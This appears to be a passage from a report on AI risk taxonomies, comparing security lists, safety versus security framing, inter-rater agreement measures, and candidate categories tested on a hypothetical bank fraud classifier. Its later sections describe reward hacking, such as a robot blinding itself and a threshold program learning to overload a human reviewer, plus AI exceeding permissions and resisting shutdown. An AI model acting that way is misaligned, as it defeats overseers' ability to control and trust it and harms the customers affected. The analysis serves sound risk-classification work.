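| MITRE CWE | Weaknesses in products | No | A mistake in design or construction | MITRE | Groups related weaknesses and records chains |
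| NIST attack taxonomy | Classes of attack | Yes | "Widely studied and effective", no threshold | The report's authors | Repeats some attacks under several goals |
| BIML top ten | Risks in a learning system | No | Analysts' judgement | BIML's researchers | Sorts the longer list by component |
| Microsoft agent taxonomy | Failure modes | No | Test results or a plausible scenario | Microsoft's red team | Separates security from safety, but some events fit both |
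| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks | No | Three essential conditions, no past incident | Each provider, except for four specified risks | Counts compounding with other risks towards listing |
| Chang and colleagues | Attacker objectives, techniques and harmful content | Only for the attack part | No threshold | Cisco's researchers | Gives each technique one main objective |
| Huwyler | Threats in nine domains | No | Documented evidence and a distinct appearance in operation | The author | None stated |

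People who compile lists without requiring that each risk involve an attacker often rely on judgement, but they can start from incidents instead. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) derives 29 groups of vulnerabilities from more than 1,200 incidents. The groups range from bad inputs to harms after deployment.

### Why a list might require an attacker

Unlike an accident, an attacker adapts to a defence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to check for changes caused by noise. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Lin and colleagues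 conclude that safety, which concerns unintended harm, and security, which concerns deliberate attacks, need different methods.

The difference also affects how engineers estimate risk. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. Suppose the bank processes two million payments a day and its classifier wrongly freezes a harmless account once in a million payments. By accident, the fault will affect about two customers a day. An extortionist who learns what triggers it could freeze 4,000 accounts in an afternoon.

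Engineers can therefore deal with accidents by reducing the average loss over the conditions they expect, but against an attacker they have to reduce the largest loss that any available attack could cause. The two aims can favour different models. One version of the bank's classifier might wrongly freeze 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments but always fail on one unusual pattern. Another might freeze 2 in 1,000 but fail no more than 5% of the time on any pattern. The first is better only if nobody is attacking.

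A wide scope could also push attacks off a short list. Lambros and Wilson report that 2,394 (36%) of the 6,639 incident records that OWASP's project sorted fell outside all 20 candidate categories. Many of these concerned predictive AI, such as face recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. A top ten for all machine learning would have to include such harms, which might displace poisoning or model theft.

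Even without a limit on length, a broad heading can lead readers to overlook one of the subjects it covers. Qi and colleagues found that the technical report for one language model used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses concerned attacks on the model. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that makers of medical devices considered cybersecurity, even though they were already required to manage safety risks.

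### Why the requirement leaves out too much

Alice's message can also support the opposite conclusion. A message authentication code detects accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer who uses one to guard against an attacker will also detect changes caused by noise. In both cases, the weakness is that Bob can't tell whether the message has changed. Whether there is an attacker determines how strong the control must be.

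A limit on the bank's automatic freezes also works with or without an attacker, as long as an extortionist can't raise the limit. Lin and colleagues accept that attackers can exploit unintended flaws, and that emergency shutdowns need protection from tampering.

Lin and colleagues note that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. So a list shouldn't assume that a measure against attackers also reduces accidents, or that a measure against accidents also protects against attackers.

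Requiring an attacker also forces analysts to decide what somebody intended before they can file an incident. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. Agreement was lowest at two boundaries, one of them between improper and malicious use. Qi and colleagues describe a similar grey area, in which people feed a system harmful inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A builder would have needed much the same protection whether users were playing a prank or attempting sabotage.

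The word "security" can also exclude autonomy and oversight because of whom it protects. Qi and colleagues say that security typically protects a system from outsiders, while safety protects the outside world from the system. But who is harmed is a separate question from whether anybody meant harm. If an extortionist caused the mass freeze, a definition based on intent would put the event under security, while one based on who is harmed would put at least part of it under safety, because many of the victims would be customers outside the bank.

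Qi and colleagues place excessive reliance on AI and loss of control over autonomous systems among problems historically associated with safety. They warn that safety and security overlap, but a security list that copied their division would omit both problems. Chang and colleagues define AI security more broadly, including accountability because autonomous systems act with permissions people have given them. Yet none of their 19 objectives covers a reviewer who fails to stop a harmful action.

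Security lists would do better to record whether a risk involves an attacker than to require one. Each entry could state whether the harm can happen by accident, whether somebody could cause it on purpose, and which controls work in each case. If an attacker could trigger the failure, the builder would test the worst case as well as the average. ATLAS can reasonably still require an attacker because it serves red teams. A general list can use other conditions to limit the number of entries.

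### Seven conditions for a category

Problems with existing categories suggest seven conditions.

1. **A distinct mechanism.** Two entries should differ in how the harm comes about. By OWASP's definitions, data poisoning and model skewing don't.

2. **A stated protected asset.** Lin and colleagues count a model, its data and the critical functions it performs as assets. That leaves out bystanders such as the woman killed in Tempe, so a list that includes accidents needs a wider set of assets.

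3. **A clear boundary.** Lambros and Wilson checked how often OWASP's classifiers were right when they assigned a record to a category. The figure was 93% for prompt injection and supply chain but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. They attribute the variation to how clearly each definition separates a category from its neighbours. Hidden context exposure, for example, reached only 31%, partly because attackers often uncover hidden instructions in order to write a better prompt injection.

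4. **One level of abstraction.** Entries should describe the same kind of thing. A deepfake video made to spread political lies fits three of OWASP's 20 candidates, because one describes false output, another describes the use of AI as a weapon, and a third describes an attack through images, audio or video. In Cisco's taxonomy, "Jailbreak" is both an attacker's objective and a technique for achieving it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of the harm it caused. A project can record both, but in different fields.

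5. **Graded evidence.** ATLAS already labels laboratory results and real attacks differently. A fixed minimum of incidents would exclude new risks. Voters on the language-model list ranked the poisoning of an agent's memory fourth, for example, but it came sixteenth by incidents. The cause of an incident needs a grade as well as the event itself. In an early trial described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, annotators labelled 41 incidents, and just over half of their annotations recorded something potential instead of something known.

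6. **A responsible owner with a usable control.** Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where a weapons detector took a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police handcuffed him, and nobody had to confirm the alarm first. The maker could improve the detector, but the school could have added a confirmation step that limited the harm from any false alarm. An entry should identify who can make such a change.

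7. **A test for presence.** CWE's entry for classifiers that don't "adequately" handle altered inputs has no test until a bank decides what share of such inputs its classifier must catch.

A project may have good reason to relax some of these conditions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It keeps overlapping threats from OWASP and MITRE because insurers refer to those catalogues, and because two threats that look alike to a security team may fall under different policies. The overlap matters little to someone looking up a policy, but it would distort a count of incidents.

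### Measuring whether people classify alike

Every incident can fit somewhere in a taxonomy even if two people would classify the incidents differently. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents in one sample fit the nine domains. Broad domains make this easier, and 81 of the incidents (61%) fell under Misuse. Huwyler doesn't report whether a second person would have classified them the same way.

The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

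kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into "oversight failure" and "other", and each uses each label 50 times. If they assigned the labels at random, they would agree about half the time, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. They actually agree on 70 incidents, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means they achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

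A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common. If each analyst had put 90 of the incidents under "other", chance agreement would have been 0.82. Agreement on 88 incidents would then have given a kappa of only 0.33.

Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. By a common convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure on a sample of 150 incidents. They therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional.

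Agreement is often better when the categories are narrow and the coders follow written rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 31 service failures, which engineers sorted into four causes with a rulebook. It also describes a trial round that its raters used to improve the rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports lower agreement on whether incidents matched a broader topic, with an average kappa of 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. These averages come from only a few pairs of people.

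Coders can also agree well on average but poorly on one category. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders reached an average alpha of 0.94 on cases from the AI Incident Database, but only 0.43 for AI in recruitment. One coder included cases where software decided to dismiss an employee, while the other put them under the supervision of staff by AI. A sentence in the definition saying where dismissals belong could have prevented this disagreement.

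When coders can give an incident several labels, researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them. The index doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Three coders averaged 0.71 with the AI security taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), but they tagged only five incidents. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less experience than the third.

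Perfect agreement on a small sample isn't very strong evidence either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 after the author and a second expert agreed on all 20 incidents. Two people who agree on 90% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. The author also knew the second expert, although the expert didn't see the author's labels beforehand.

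Compilers can use disagreement between labellers to improve their definitions. In *HarmPot* (2024), a study of social media posts, agreement on how much harm a post could cause rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added others and clarified their instructions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) reports nine rounds of labelling on 39 incidents and uses alpha to find definitions that people read differently.

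People seem to agree far less about how serious a risk is. In *Farsight* (2024), raters scored 895 possible harms from AI applications, and their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. Muhammad and colleagues multiply likelihood by impact and hope to get reproducible scores. If the people who supply those two numbers disagree as much as the raters did, multiplying them won't make the result reliable. Incident data might help estimate likelihood, but it doesn't necessarily confirm what practitioners believe. Lambros and Wilson compared the vote with the incident ranking, using a version of kappa that penalises small differences less than large ones. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

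None of these figures applies to a category for autonomy or oversight. A project that added such a category should have several people sort the same incidents and publish their level of agreement on that category separately. It should also let them record more than one failure per incident. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one main failure per incident, so they counted the school's false alarm as a reliability failure and noted the missing confirmation step without counting it.

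### Four candidates on the fraud classifier

The table applies the seven conditions to four possible entries, using the bank's fraud classifier as the main case. It treats the list as a list of weaknesses because builders can look for a weakness before anything goes wrong.

| Condition | Insufficient human oversight | Actions beyond authorisation | Reward hacking | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
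| Distinct mechanism | No. It combines overload, distraction and missing approval | No. Many flaws lead to it | Yes | No |
| Protected asset | Customers' access to their money | Customers' accounts | Whatever the reward fails to measure | None in particular |
| Clear boundary | No. "Insufficient" sets no level | Only if the bank has written down its limits | Yes, if part of the system learns from a reward | No |
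| Same level as other weaknesses | Yes | No. It is an event | No. It is a behaviour | No. It describes a whole system |
| Graded evidence | Real incidents, including the Tempe collision | Real incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion | Real incidents, including the same intrusion | Depends on the definition |
| Owner and control | The fraud team's manager can limit workload | Engineers can restrict permissions | Whoever sets the reward can change it | Unclear |
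| Test for presence | Put known errors in the review queue | Compare permissions with approved actions | Check whether the reward can rise as results get worse | None |

None of the four passes every condition under its usual name. "Insufficient human oversight" needs a narrower definition, such as "people must review a system's decisions but, under foreseeable conditions, can't find and correct the harmful ones in time". A project could call this "ineffective human review" and list overload, inattention and lack of information as sub-entries, because they call for different controls.

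The bank could carry out part of the test on paper. If a proper check takes two minutes and the reviewer works for seven and a half hours, she can check 225 freezes a day. The 4,000 freezes would have taken her almost 18 working days. Her review also wouldn't come "in time", because she doesn't start until the next working day, so customers would be without their money overnight even if she reviewed every freeze perfectly.

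"Actions beyond authorisation" doesn't describe the mass freeze, because the bank had approved every freeze. It would fit if the software's login could also close accounts and, after a faulty update, the software closed every account that scored above 98. The underlying weakness would be that the software has wider permissions than its authorised task requires. An entry named after that weakness would pass, because engineers can compare what the login can do with what the bank has approved.

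The mass freeze needs its own entry, perhaps called "unlimited automatic action". It would cover a consequential action that the operator has authorised but that the system can repeat without a limit or fresh approval. To test for it, the bank could run the software on a simulated day of unfamiliar payments and count the freezes before anything stopped them. With two entries, "authorised" should mean permitted by the bank, so the new entry covers harm that the bank permitted even though it did not intend it. Anything the bank did not permit belongs under the permissions entry.

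"Reward hacking" comes closest to meeting the criteria as written. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that meets its goal of a mess-free environment by disabling its own vision so that it can't find any mess. The bank's classifier learns from labelled payments and doesn't act to earn a reward, so the entry doesn't apply to it at present. Widening the definition to cover retraining on the reviewer's bulk approvals would be a mistake, because that problem comes from unchecked feedback, the weakness that the fraud ring exploited.

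The entry would apply if the bank added a program that adjusted the freezing threshold and earned a point for every freeze the reviewer confirmed. At a threshold of 90, the reviewer might receive 100 cases, study them carefully and confirm 60, while at 70 she might receive 1,000 and approve 950 in bulk. The program would learn to overload her, though nobody had intended it to. In a list of weaknesses, the entry should be "exploitable reward", meaning a reward that a system can increase without achieving what its designers wanted. The bank could control this weakness by rewarding the program only for frauds that an independent check had confirmed.

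"Rogue AI" should not be a category because it could refer to an agent that exceeds its permissions, exploits its reward, resists shutdown or works for a criminal, and these need different controls. A project could keep the name as a search term that leads readers to the narrower entries. If the concern is that people can't stop a system, "no reliable way to stop" would be a better name. A bank with automatic freezes, for example, could test for this by timing how long its staff take to switch them off.

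### When a missing control can be a category

Ineffective human review and unlimited automatic action both describe weak or missing controls. One objection to listing them as risks is that a missing control harms nobody until something else goes wrong. Another is that the people compiling the list could turn any control into a risk category by adding "insufficient" to its name, and the list would then contain every control twice.

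Neither objection rules out such entries in a list of weaknesses. OWASP's web application list already has a category for missing logging and monitoring. But a missing control doesn't belong in a list of attacks. Chang and colleagues define subtechniques as variations on an attack method, yet they include "Insufficient Access Controls", which is a weakness an attacker can exploit rather than a method of attack.

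The entry must also specify which action needs the control, what harm the control would prevent, and when the control counts as missing. "No human in the loop" is too vague, since a bank's spam filter can work well without a person approving each decision. "The software can freeze more than 200 accounts an hour without approval" is specific enough, although each bank would have to choose its own number.

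A missing control also shouldn't have its own entry if the control would only fix a weakness already on the list. If "training on unchecked feedback" is an entry, "insufficient checking of feedback" adds nothing. The missing limit on freezes is different, because the bank could add one without changing the classifier. Better training might have prevented the mistake about the rent payments, but a limit of 200 freezes an hour would have restricted the damage from that mistake and from others nobody had foreseen.
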